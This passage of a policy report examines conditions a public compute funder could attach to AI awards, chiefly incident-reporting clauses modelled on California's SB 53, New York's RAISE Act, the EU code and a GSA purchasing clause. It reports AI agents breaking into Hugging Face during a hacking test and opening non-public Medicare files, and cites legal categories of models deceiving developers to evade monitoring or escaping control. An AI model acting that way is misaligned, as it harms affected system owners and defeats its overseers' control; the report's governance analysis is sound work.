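Researchers could learn to write whatever satisfies the panel without changing their work. One Stanford researcher who went through several rounds of review called the last one "busy work", because the questions were never going to change the project. *Needed* (Novitzky, 2020) describes a study which found that the EU's policies on responsible research, which ask scientists to consider the social effects of their work, often didn't lead to action under Horizon 2020. Applicants may also learn that they only have to keep answering questions if the panel eventually approves every proposal, as Stanford's did in its first year.

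Stanford's panel approved every project, but its review could still have had substance. The panel was trying to improve projects, and it raised new ethical issues on 26 of the 35 seed proposals. At least one member had wanted to veto several projects, so the panel's agreement wasn't automatic. Bernstein told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that he had expected researchers to complain about red tape, and was surprised that all the survey's respondents were willing to submit to the review again. Their willingness is some evidence that the review was useful, because busy academics have little patience for pointless forms, but it could also mean that the review was pleasant and undemanding.

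There is fairly good evidence that reviewers find risks applicants have missed. There is much less evidence that applicants then change their work, and nobody has shown that the public is safer as a result. A funder can make these outcomes more likely by asking for commitments it can check. For example, if an applicant commits to "run the funder's break-in tests after 250,000 GPU-hours", an auditor can check whether the results exist. A promise to "take security seriously" is too vague to audit.

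Horizon Europe's simplified appraisal spares most applicants extra requirements, which is an advantage if their projects really are harmless. The Commission could check this by giving a random 1 per cent of the roughly 13,600 cleared projects, or about 136, to a second panel that didn't know the first one's decision. If the second panel regularly found serious problems, the Commission would know that its screening had become too light. These results would be a better measure of whether the review works than the number of forms.

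## Incident-reporting conditions

Reviewers and testers examine a model on dates the funder chooses, but an agent can break into a stranger's server at any time, even a year after the last review. The funder will usually find out only if the developer reports it. Osier's reporting clause gives the company 72 hours to report an incident, but doesn't specify whether an event during a test counts, how sure Osier must be before the 72 hours begin, or what the funder may do with the report.

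No known grant or compute award has a fuller clause on AI incidents. The closest templates are a California law, a New York law, a European code and a US purchasing clause. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also proposes a reporting system for developers of the most capable AI models.

### How much harm makes an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds:

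1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to one event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

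Only the fourth kind of incident covers near misses. The first kind would not apply if a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet used them to hurt anyone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines a critical safety incident in the same words, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a much broader earlier version, which covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights or the model acting without a user's request. The legislature replaced that version through an amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

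The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its incident-reporting provisions cover deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt.

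Kolt and colleagues want developers to report near misses as well. They point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harm from deployed AI systems. Near misses can reveal the weaknesses that lead to disasters while there is still time to fix them.

California's definition would be much too narrow for a grant. If Osier's agent copied 10,000 patient records from a hospital and nobody was hurt, the company would probably not have to report it. Osier would also fall outside both state laws, because they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 500,000 GPU-hours come to about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of that threshold. SB 53 also provides for planning a public cluster, CalCompute, but doesn't make incident reporting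 a condition of using it.

A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for a repeated violation in New York, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). A legislature should be careful about attaching penalties of that size to minor events, so the states' high threshold is reasonable. A funder that asks for a one-page report and puts only future allocations at risk can reasonably ask about smaller incidents.

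### Tests and internal use

In Osier's break-in tests, the agent attacks a sealed copy of a network. If it exploits 14 of the 40 planted holes, that is a test result, which Osier must already submit under the testing clause. If the agent escapes the sealed copy and enters a real company's server, that is an incident, even though it happened during a test.

The existing texts mostly follow this approach. The Californian and New York laws have no general exemption for tests. They exclude deception only when it occurs in a test designed to provoke it, and their reporting forms must include a question on whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The European code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including the period before release.

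Internal use matters because a developer often gives an unreleased model to its own engineers first. Osier's engineers might let the agent work overnight with passwords that no customer would give it. A reporting clause limited to released products would not cover anything the agent did with those passwords.

### When the clock starts

The four texts start their clocks at different moments:

| Text | The clock starts when | First report due | Who receives it |
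|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| European code | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
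| Federal purchasing clause | The contractor discovers the incident | 72 hours | The contracting officer and the federal cybersecurity agency |

The European deadline depends on the harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first two are presumably the shortest because a quick warning can stop a disruption or breach from spreading. California and New York also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

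New York's wording leaves a developer less room to delay than California's. In California, a developer could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its investigation ended. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, even if its lawyers are still investigating.

### Two events from 2026

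Two events involving OpenAI show how much the starting point matters. There is no known grant clause that applied to either of them.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI traced it to its own agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability.

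In the other case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The table shows when a 72-hour report would have been due, counting three days from each date.

| The clock runs from | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 14 July, counting from the first day of the attack | 21 June |
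| Knowledge of the event | 19 July, if OpenAI learned of the attack when Hugging Face disclosed it | Between 4 August and 3 September |
| Attribution to the company's own agent | 23 July | Probably the same as for knowledge |

The Medicare case is another reason not to count the reporting deadline from the date of the event, since the report would have been due weeks before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

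The Hugging Face attack shows why a reporting duty should not begin as soon as a developer knows of the event. By 19 July, OpenAI would have had to report a break-in that it had not yet connected to its own agents, as would every other developer that was bound by the same clause and had read the news.

Starting the clock at attribution is fairer, but it lets a developer delay its report by investigating slowly. If OpenAI had taken until 20 August to compare its records with the attack, the report would have been due on 23 August. A company may also never be completely certain that its own agent was responsible. The New York standard is a good compromise if the clock starts once the developer has good reason to believe both that an incident happened and that its model was involved. For the Hugging Face attack, the clock would then have started by 20 July.

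In the Medicare case, even the most generous reading of a 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident would have required a report by 3 September, a week before OpenAI told the Australian government. Under California's 15-day deadline, a report on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI had learned of the event on or after 26 August. But most of the 12-week delay came before OpenAI knew, and a shorter deadline would not have reduced that part of it, so the clause also has to require the developer to look for incidents.

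The definitions of a reportable incident matter as much as the reporting deadlines. Neither event is known to have killed or injured anyone, so probably neither would count as a critical safety incident in California unless an agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes. Under the European code, the Hugging Face attack would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a report due on 25 July. Under Osier's clause, both events would count if the agents had exceeded their authorised limits.

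### Who reads the report and what they may do with it

Kolt and colleagues want a government body that receives reports to be able to keep secrets, understand the technical details, act on what it learns and judge impartially. A research funder's programme office may struggle with all four. It also picked the project, so it has some interest in the project looking successful. A separate incident desk, perhaps shared by several funders, would be better suited to the role and could send reports of break-ins to a cybersecurity agency.

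Their proposal would also share information about incidents and near misses with independent experts and other developers. Developers would receive it only if they contributed reports themselves, which gives them a reason to join. A public cluster could adopt this easily, because its awards would already require every recipient to report.

However, none of these arrangements guarantees that the victim finds out about the incident. If an agent has entered a server, the server's owner can change the passwords and check what is missing, which neither the funder nor a rival developer can do. California and New York require developers to report to a state office, and their 24-hour rule requires a warning to a public authority, but not necessarily to the owner. A funding condition should require the developer to warn the owner directly.

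California and New York both exempt the reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), California will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The public will get only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

Keeping an incident report confidential doesn't stop officials from using it against the company that filed it. SB 53 doesn't prohibit this, and neither do the reporting and penalty sections of the RAISE Act. In New York, the office that receives the reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, the official who can sue developers for breaking the law.

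Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, rules that protect a company from legal liability arising from its reports. Three of the ten authors were working at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from such protection, but the argument for it doesn't depend on who makes it. A funder can offer only a small safe harbour, because its own promise not to punish Osier wouldn't bind a prosecutor, another agency or a hospital that wants to sue.

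### The federal purchasing clause in a grant

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, published a draft clause for AI contracts titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft required contractors to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovery, send daily updates until they had resolved it, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

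The GSA issued a revised clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The revision kept the 72-hour, daily-update and 90-day requirements but covers fewer incidents. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), an incident must affect a language model used for the contract and potentially affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. For cloud systems with federal security approval, a report the contractor already sends under other federal cybersecurity rules can also satisfy the clause if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time.

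A second 72-hour reporting period covers material violations of the clause itself and starts only when the contractor has "actual knowledge" of the violation, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The clause temporarily departs from the GSA's ordinary rules, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow.

A funder that copied the incident duty into Osier's grant would probably never receive a report. The duty protects the government as a customer, so it applies only when government data passes through the model. Osier's agent handles data from Osier's customers, so it could break into other companies' systems without triggering the duty. To cover such break-ins, the funder would have to replace "government data" with any data or system that the agent had no permission to use.

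Three other things would change:

- The remedy would be different. Under the issued clause, which Will (2026) describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may suspend its use of the model at any time. A funder doesn't use Osier's agent, so it would have to withhold compute or future awards instead.
- The duty would have to last longer. A contractor reports while it is serving the government, but Osier may still be selling its agent years after the grant ends.
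- Daily updates would be excessive. A large contractor may have a security team on call, whereas a five-person laboratory would spend the first week writing updates when it should be finding the fault.

Another GSA requirement for contractors would suit a grant without changes. According to Will, contractors have seven days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. A funder could learn from such a notice that Osier's test results no longer apply to the agent people are using.

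*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir objected to the GSA's June draft because firms like itself would answer for AI models they do not control. Nvidia worried instead that the duties would fall on publishers of open models who never see any government data. Osier would be in a similar position if a customer ran Osier's agent on the customer's own machines. Osier should have to pass on what it learns from customers, but the funder shouldn't blame it for events it had no way to see.

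The approval memo that New York's governor issued when she signed the RAISE Act would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company has modified its model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo.

### A model clause for Osier

A fuller version of Osier's reporting clause could read:

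> Osier must report any event in which a coding agent trained wholly or partly with the awarded GPU-hours injures someone, damages property, exposes private data, or enters a system or opens a file without authorisation. This duty applies during training, testing, internal use and customer use, but not to an event that stays inside a sealed test environment. Osier must send a first report to the funder's incident desk, and warn the owner of any affected system, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that such an event has happened and that its agent was involved. If anyone is in immediate danger, Osier must alert the emergency services at once. The first report may be incomplete, but a full account is due within 30 days. Once a month, Osier must also send the incident desk a list of near misses, meaning events that would have been reportable if one last safeguard, or luck, had not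 prevented them. Osier must keep the agent activity logs it holds for a year, check them every week for reportable events, and ask its customers to tell it about any that they find. The incident desk will keep reports confidential as far as the law allows and will not show them to staff who decide on awards, but it may publish anonymous summaries. The funder will not penalise Osier for an event that Osier reported honestly and on time, unless Osier caused it deliberately. If Osier fails to report, the funder may refuse it new allocations for two years. These duties last until two years after Osier stops offering the agent. If Osier sells the agent, it must make the buyer accept them.

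The first paragraph relies on authorisation because an engineer can often check that in a day by comparing the logs with the agent's permissions, while the value of the damage may take months to establish. Relying on authorisation also brings in some trivial events, such as an agent opening the wrong folder on a customer's laptop, but each of those needs a report of only a few lines.

The sealed environment in the second paragraph gives Osier a reason to build its tests properly, because a company that runs break-in tests on a machine connected to the internet will have more to report than one that disconnects the machine first.

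The third paragraph sets one deadline for the warning and a later one for the explanation. If an engineer notices a break-in at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the first report is due by 6 p.m. on Monday. That leaves one working day, which is enough to write a page on what happened and whom it affected, but not to find out why the agent did it.

Near misses can wait for the monthly list because they don't require anyone to change a password or warn a customer the same day. The definition excludes routine blocks, such as a firewall stopping the agent at the first of four barriers, because the system is working normally in those cases.

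The weekly check exists because of cases like the Medicare one. If one of Osier's agents had opened those files on 18 June, a weekly check that caught it would have done so by 25 June, and the report would have been due by 28 June. The check could be a simple program that lists every system the agent has contacted and marks those outside its permissions. It would miss an agent that misused a system it was allowed to enter, and it can't examine logs that only a customer holds.

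Paragraphs 7 and 8 repair the original clause, whose penalty lapsed with the last GPU-hour and which didn't bind a buyer of the agent.

The clause does not require Osier to withdraw or redesign the agent after an incident, so the duty remains procedural. A funder that wants the power to stop an agent should put that power in a separate term and justify it on its own.

### Too many reports, leaked secrets and punished honesty

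A funder could easily receive more reports than it can read. Suppose that 40 recipients each run an agent that performs 10,000 tasks a day, and that a safeguard blocks a forbidden action in one task in 1,000. If every block needed its own report, the funder would receive 400 reports a day, or 146,000 a year. If recipients sent monthly lists instead, it would receive 480 a year, and most of the blocks would not appear on them. The funder would also receive reports of actual break-ins, which are the ones it most needs to read.

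Even 480 near-miss lists need a qualified reader. Kolt and colleagues say that one of the main obstacles to their proposal is weak capacity in the bodies that receive reports. A funder with only one qualified person should drop the near-miss lists and keep the 72-hour reports, because unread lists take up grant recipients' time without protecting anyone.

Trade secrets are a smaller problem than developers sometimes suggest. Under the system Kolt and colleagues propose, an incident report would describe the dangerous behaviour but not the model's architecture, training methods, compute or data. Osier can explain that its agent used a stolen password to enter a server, and it doesn't have to reveal how it trained the agent.

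A leak could still do harm in other ways. If a report describes an unrepaired security hole, a criminal who obtains the report can use the hole. Osier should therefore give the technical details to the system's owner first, and leave them out of the report to the funder until the owner has repaired it. Anonymous summaries can also reveal which company had an accident. If only one of ten companies on a cluster builds coding agents, everyone there will know which one had a coding-agent accident, so the incident desk should combine its summaries with those of other programmes.

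The objection about candour is the most serious of the three. Suppose Osier finds that its agent has entered a stranger's server. It thinks that if it reports this honestly, there is a 50 per cent chance it will lose its next allocation, worth $1 million. If it says nothing, it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the funder will find out and refuse the allocation for that reason. The expected cost is $500,000 for reporting and $100,000 for staying silent, so a company that cares only about money will stay silent. If Osier believes the promise in paragraph 7, it will expect to lose little more than the time it takes to write the report.

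Osier has more reason to believe the promise if the people who award compute never see the reports. In US aviation, pilots can similarly send confidential safety reports to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. The FAA may not use those reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

A funder's promise not to use incident reports against recipients could protect careless companies as well as honest ones. A developer might report the same kind of break-in every month, fix nothing and keep its funding. The funder can make later safety tests harder, or judge the developer's next application on security plans that every applicant must provide. It should not use the reports themselves, because other recipients would hear about it and stop writing them.

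The funder's promise also doesn't protect Osier from anyone else. A hospital could still sue over stolen records, and its lawyers might demand the report as evidence, so Osier's own lawyers will probably advise it to write as little as the clause allows. Only a legislature can give fuller protection, and it would have to decide whether better information is worth making it harder for victims to prove their case.

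To encourage honest participation, Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. A public cluster could instead hold back 50,000 of Osier's 500,000 GPU-hours and release them as the company shows that it has checked its logs. The release should depend on the checks, not on how many incidents they find, because a developer that looks carefully will often report more incidents.

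## Which developers a condition reaches

A clause like Osier's binds only the companies and laboratories that accept the award. Whether a developer accepts depends on how much the award is worth, how burdensome the conditions are, and what alternatives it has.

### The acceptance rule

A developer accepts an award only if the award's value, minus the cost of the required testing, reporting and disclosure, is greater than the gain from the next best offer.

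Osier expects to earn $400,000 from its agent. If it had to rent the chips for $1 million, it would lose $600,000, so without the award it would drop the project and gain nothing. It will therefore accept any conditions that cost it less than $400,000. If the break-in tests cost $20,000 and the reporting duties another $30,000, Osier will sign.

Suppose a frontier developer plans a similar agent that would bring in $60 million a year. It can easily afford to rent the chips, so the award would only save it $1 million. If the tests delayed the release by a week, the company would lose about $1.15 million in sales and would do better to refuse the award. The award saves companies of any size the same amount, but delay and disclosure usually cost larger companies more.

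The rule also favours developers with little to disclose. Rowan, a fictional competitor of Osier, would also gain $400,000 from an award, but earlier versions of its agent have broken into strangers' servers. Rowan expects the next version to do the same and thinks it would lose contracts worth $500,000 if its customers found out, so it refuses the award. The funder then gets clean reports from Osier and nothing from Rowan, and could wrongly conclude that coding agents rarely cause trouble. Confidential reporting helps, because Rowan may sign if it believes its customers won't see the reports.

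Banking offers some evidence for this pattern. During the financial crisis of 2008–09, the US government offered banks bailout money with limits on executives' pay. According to Hayward (2012), 35 of 263 publicly traded banks approved for the money refused it, and the pay limits discouraged some of them. ScienceBlog reports that banks with higher-paid chief executives were more likely to refuse, and that the banks that refused did just as well as those that accepted. The limits may therefore have deterred banks that didn't need the money.

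That result might suit a finance ministry, because it reserved public money for banks that needed it. A similar result would be worse for a funder that wants to learn about dangerous AI models, because the developers that can do without its money include those with the most capable models. But 228 of the banks accepted, which shows that some recipients will accept unwelcome conditions when other money is hard to find.

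### How much computing an award buys

The Californian and New York laws apply above 10^26 operations, and Osier's award provides less than 1 per cent of that. The table shows what larger training runs would need if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osier's award (7.2 × 10^23 operations) | 500,000 | $1 million | 4 days |
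| 10^24 operations | 694,000 | $1.4 million | 6 days |
| 10^25 operations | 6.9 million | $14 million | 58 days |
| 10^26 operations | 69 million | $139 million | 19 months |

Five thousand chips is about the size of the NAIRR Pilot, the best-known US programme. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts the pilot's capacity at around 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 quintillion operations a second), equivalent to roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, so the sustained rate assumed above is about half that. At that rate, the entire pilot would perform about 6.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, so all its users together would fall short of the threshold for a single model.

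The estimate dates from August 2025, and the pilot may have grown since. Even if it had tripled, one project would have to use every chip for more than six months to reach 10^26, and a programme that serves a whole country's researchers is unlikely to allow that.

Private spending is far larger than public spending. Brookfield's 2026 estimate for its complex at Paducah implies about $70 billion for equipment alone. EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputing programme, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to Nagar and Eaves. Europe planned to buy nine more supercomputers and triple the programme's AI capacity, but the programme would still cost a fraction of what the Paducah site would.

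Public programmes also choose users who have few alternatives. Davies and Vipra found that most of these programmes primarily serve researchers. EuroHPC gives companies free computing too, but only if they commit to publishing their results. A university group would probably publish anyway, so the condition hardly affects it. A frontier developer that earns its revenue from unpublished methods would lose far more by publishing than the computing is worth.

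Large companies sometimes train models on government compute. Nagar and Eaves report that Huawei trained some of its Pangu models on supercomputers at China's state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory. US export controls limit the supply of advanced chips to China, so a large Chinese company may have worse alternatives to government compute than an American one, and may accept stricter conditions.

### Compute triggers and capability triggers

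A funder that copied the 10^26 threshold into its awards would require almost no recipients to do safety testing. It could choose 10^24 instead, which would cover projects a little larger than Osier's. But a compute threshold works badly for specialised models at any level.

Suppose a university laboratory uses 20,000 GPU-hours, worth $40,000, to train a model that designs changes to viruses. The training uses about 2.9 × 10^22 operations, or 0.03 per cent of the states' threshold, but the model could still be more dangerous than Osier's agent. To cover it, the funder would need a threshold of around 10^22 operations, or 7,000 GPU-hours, which would also cover many harmless weather and astronomy projects.

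In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for using compute to govern AI, but list small, narrow models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of that approach. They also warn that subsidised compute for academics and non-profits still needs oversight. They expect the overwhelming majority of these users to do socially beneficial work, but in other fields, poorly overseen research funding has sometimes paid for unjustifiably risky or unethical projects.

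The same paper recommends exempting small-scale computing from compute governance. That recommendation can be reconciled with the warning if the funder relies on what applicants tell it. Controlling chips and monitoring what people run on them could threaten the privacy of millions of ordinary users. A funder can learn that a laboratory wants to redesign viruses without doing either, because the laboratory has to explain its project to get the award.

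The funder can therefore add a trigger based on the type of capability:

> A recipient that trains or adapts a model to design or modify viruses, bacteria or toxins must run the funder's biological safety tests before sharing the model, however much compute it uses.

This clause would cover the university laboratory, but also a group designing a harmless virus to carry a gene therapy. The funder would therefore need a biologist who can quickly excuse such projects or give them a shorter test. A compute trigger doesn't require that judgement. It also doesn't depend on how applicants describe their work, which matters because a term like "protein modelling" could refer to designing a better laundry enzyme or a deadlier toxin.

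Capability triggers also miss abilities that nobody foresaw when training began. A compute trigger is better for large general models because it applies regardless of what the developer expects. But Sastry and colleagues point out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls as chips and algorithms improve, so a fixed compute threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models each year.

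The best design requires a test if either trigger applies. Suppose a cluster the size of the NAIRR Pilot makes 200 awards a year, of which three exceed 10^24 operations and six others involve designing organisms or toxins. At $20,000 each, nine sets of tests would cost $180,000, about 0.2 per cent of the value of a year's computing on the cluster (about $88 million at $2 a GPU-hour). The funder could pay for the tests, which would make accepting an award less costly and help the smallest laboratories most. NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* warns that poorly designed conditions can make participation too burdensome.

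### Developers that the law already binds

In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, the economists Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023) suggest judging a condition partly by whether it made a firm do something it would not have done otherwise. By that standard, a funder gains little by requiring a frontier developer to report incidents that state law already makes it report. The developer will readily agree, because it only has to send another copy of the same report.

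A condition adds something only when it requires more than the law does, such as reports of break-ins that injure nobody, access for outside testers or a direct warning to the owner of an affected server. Each added requirement makes accepting more burdensome, though, and frontier developers are the freest to refuse.

The condition can also serve as a backup if a state weakens its reporting law, perhaps to keep its federal broadband money. A duty in a signed award would last until the award ended or the parties changed its terms. This protection is limited because the federal government could drop the condition from future awards.

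By contrast, the state laws don't cover small recipients such as Osier, so everything the funder learns about Osier's agent is new. Conditions on public compute therefore add the most information about small developers, which readily accept the conditions, and the least about the large developers whose models are generally the most capable.

### Bargaining power in industrial policy

Governments faced similar problems long before AI, when they attached conditions to support for shipyards, factories and wind farms. Mazzucato and Rodrik sort such conditions along four dimensions. They count a requirement as a condition only if the firm must do something beyond the subsidized activity, such as train workers or cut pollution, so an export subsidy that only produces more exports doesn't qualify. Osier's duties to test and report meet that definition.

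| Dimension | What the government decides | Osier's award |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour targeted | Whether to seek fair access to the product, steer the firm's work, share its profits or make it reinvest them | Steers Osier towards finding and reporting dangers |
| Fixed or negotiable | Whether every firm gets the same terms | Fixed in the call for applications |
| Risks and rewards | Who pays if the project fails and who gains if it succeeds | The funder supplies the compute, and Osier pays for the tests and keeps the earnings |
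| Measurement and monitoring | How to check that the firm complied | Test results are easy to check, but unreported incidents are not |

The taxonomy describes the terms of a deal but doesn't predict which firms will accept it. That depends heavily on bargaining power. Mazzucato and Rodrik don't classify their cases by bargaining power, but two of the cases clearly show the difference it makes.

In the ScotWind leasing round, the Scottish government had a resource that companies could not get elsewhere. Crown Estate Scotland, the public body that manages the country's seabed, offered leases for offshore wind farms in 2021. It received 74 applications and chose 20. Each applicant had to say how much it would spend on suppliers and where, and the contract made those figures binding. A developer that spends less than a quarter of what it promised will not receive its final lease.

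Scotland had 74 applicants for 20 places but was cautious in what it asked of them. Applicants set their own spending figures, with no minimum, and Scotland did not use the figures to choose the winners. Crown Estate Scotland also capped the price at £100,000 per square kilometre to keep electricity affordable. Critics complained that similar programmes in the United States and England had raised up to 18 times as much public money. Scotland could probably have asked for more, and so could a public computing cluster that turns away most of its applicants.

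The British government had less influence over large firms in its Regional Selective Assistance programme, which gave grants to companies that promised to create or protect jobs in poorer areas. Firms received the money in instalments as they met their targets, and officials visited regularly. Mazzucato and Rodrik cite a study which found that raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10 per cent. But small companies accounted for most of the effect, while larger ones took the money without changing their operations much. This may be because the larger firms could have paid for their projects themselves, so the government was rewarding them for plans they already had.

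AI funders could make the same mistake with a frontier developer by crediting their condition for tests the company would have run anyway. If the company already runs break-in tests on every model, it can accept a testing condition, collect the money and change nothing. The funder might still gain by seeing the results.

Other countries' experience also supports the acceptance rule. *Regulating via Conditionality* (Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor, 2025) reviews research on when states manage to impose conditions on business. South Korean exporters needed state help to compete abroad, so they accepted the conditions attached to it. Import barriers protected Indian manufacturers from foreign competition, so they had less need to improve and fought off attempts to discipline them. China obtained local production and technology transfers from foreign companies by controlling access to its huge market.

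Ireland attracted multinational companies with support that had few conditions, but it demanded shares, board seats and quick results from the local start-ups it funded. The multinationals could have invested in another country, which probably explains much of the difference. But Bulfone and colleagues also describe officials' fear of fraud and capture, which grew after two supported Irish firms sold out to foreign owners. A government may therefore be stricter with small firms partly because it trusts them less.

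### Land, power and permits

Public compute offers little to frontier developers, so a government that wants to reach them needs to offer something scarcer. Large data centres need land, electricity and permits, and governments control some of each. At Paducah, the building and its power supply account for about $30 billion. If borrowing costs 5 per cent a year, each month that a finished site of that value waits for electricity would cost its owner about $125 million in interest. An official who can shorten that wait can offer far more than a public compute programme that awards $1 million allocations.

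President Biden's Executive Order 14141 attempted this kind of exchange on federal land. A government could also offer one on private land. For example, it could guarantee a loan or help arrange an earlier grid connection if the owner protected model weights to an agreed standard and let government testers examine the models trained there.

Companies will probably accept the security half of such a bargain more easily than the testing half. A developer that spends $139 million on computing for one model has a good reason to stop thieves from copying it, so better security partly pays for itself. Outside testing mainly protects other people, and it can delay a release. A government should therefore negotiate both together, because if it gives away the land and the power in exchange for security alone, it will have little left to offer for testing.

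Large companies accept demanding terms when enough money is involved. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 offers semiconductor makers grants of up to $3 billion per project, and more with special approval. Mazzucato and Rodrik report that recipients may not significantly expand their chip production in China for ten years, and that those with large projects must share unexpectedly high returns with the government. The prospect of this support helped attract around $50 billion of investment, even though the terms were much more intrusive than a month of access for testers.

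It is harder for a government to attach safety conditions to permits than to money. An official usually has to decide a permit application on grounds set out in a statute, and may have no power to delay a power line because a company refuses to test its models. A government can more safely offer extra help, such as staff to speed up the paperwork, and make that help conditional. The developer can also look elsewhere, as the multinationals in Ireland could have done, unlike ScotWind's bidders, who could not lease the Scottish seabed from anyone else.

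A government could overcome this by making the alternatives worse. Sastry and colleagues discuss an extreme version called a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the world's most advanced chips and control who could use them. If the reserve were the only source of such chips, even a frontier developer would have to accept its testing conditions or stop training frontier models. Sastry and colleagues warn that this could give excessive power to the governments and officials in charge. The reserve would also remove the main justification for funding conditions, which is that developers can refuse them. A government willing to go that far should instead ask its legislature for a testing law and avoid the cost of buying the chips.

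## Whether recipients comply

A company that signs an award may still break its terms. The funder will know the next morning if Osier's test results don't arrive, but it may never find out if Osier's agent breaks into a stranger's server and Osier doesn't report it. No known study measures how well recipients obey AI safety conditions, so the evidence comes from biology, medicine, academic publishing and cybersecurity.

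### When concealment is cheaper

A recipient that looks only to its own costs will report an incident if:

> cost of reporting < chance of detection × penalty

As in the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of losing a $1 million allocation makes concealment cost Osier $100,000 on average. Suppose Osier now trusts the funder's promise not to punish honest reports. If a report would still cost it $200,000 in lawyers' fees and lost customers, Osier stays silent because concealment costs less on average.

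The funder can reverse this by changing any one of the three numbers far enough.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected cost of concealment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200,000 | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | Conceal |
| Better detection | $200,000 | 25% | $1 million | $250,000 | Report |
| Larger penalty | $200,000 | 10% | $2.5 million | $250,000 | Report |
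| Protection for those who report | $80,000 | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | Report |

Reporting becomes cheaper than concealment once the chance of detection rises above 20 per cent, the penalty rises above $2 million, or protection brings the cost of reporting below $100,000. Smaller changes can also be enough in combination. With a 15 per cent chance of detection and a $1.5 million penalty, concealment would cost Osier $225,000 on average, more than reporting would.

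"Detection" here means that the funder both discovers the breach and acts on it. A funder that discovers 40 per cent of hidden incidents but penalises only one in four of those has a detection rate of 10 per cent. It could double that rate by penalising half of the incidents it already discovers.

The rule describes a company that acts purely on calculation. Many people would report an accident whatever the consequences for them, and others miss deadlines because nobody was keeping track. The rule is still useful for comparing fields, which differ a good deal in how easily a funder can discover a breach and in what happens once it is discovered.

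### Accidents in biology laboratories

Laboratory accidents resemble AI incidents in that insiders know about them long before the funder does. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires the institutions it supports to follow its *NIH Guidelines* when they work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. According to NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), these institutions must report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses within 30 days.

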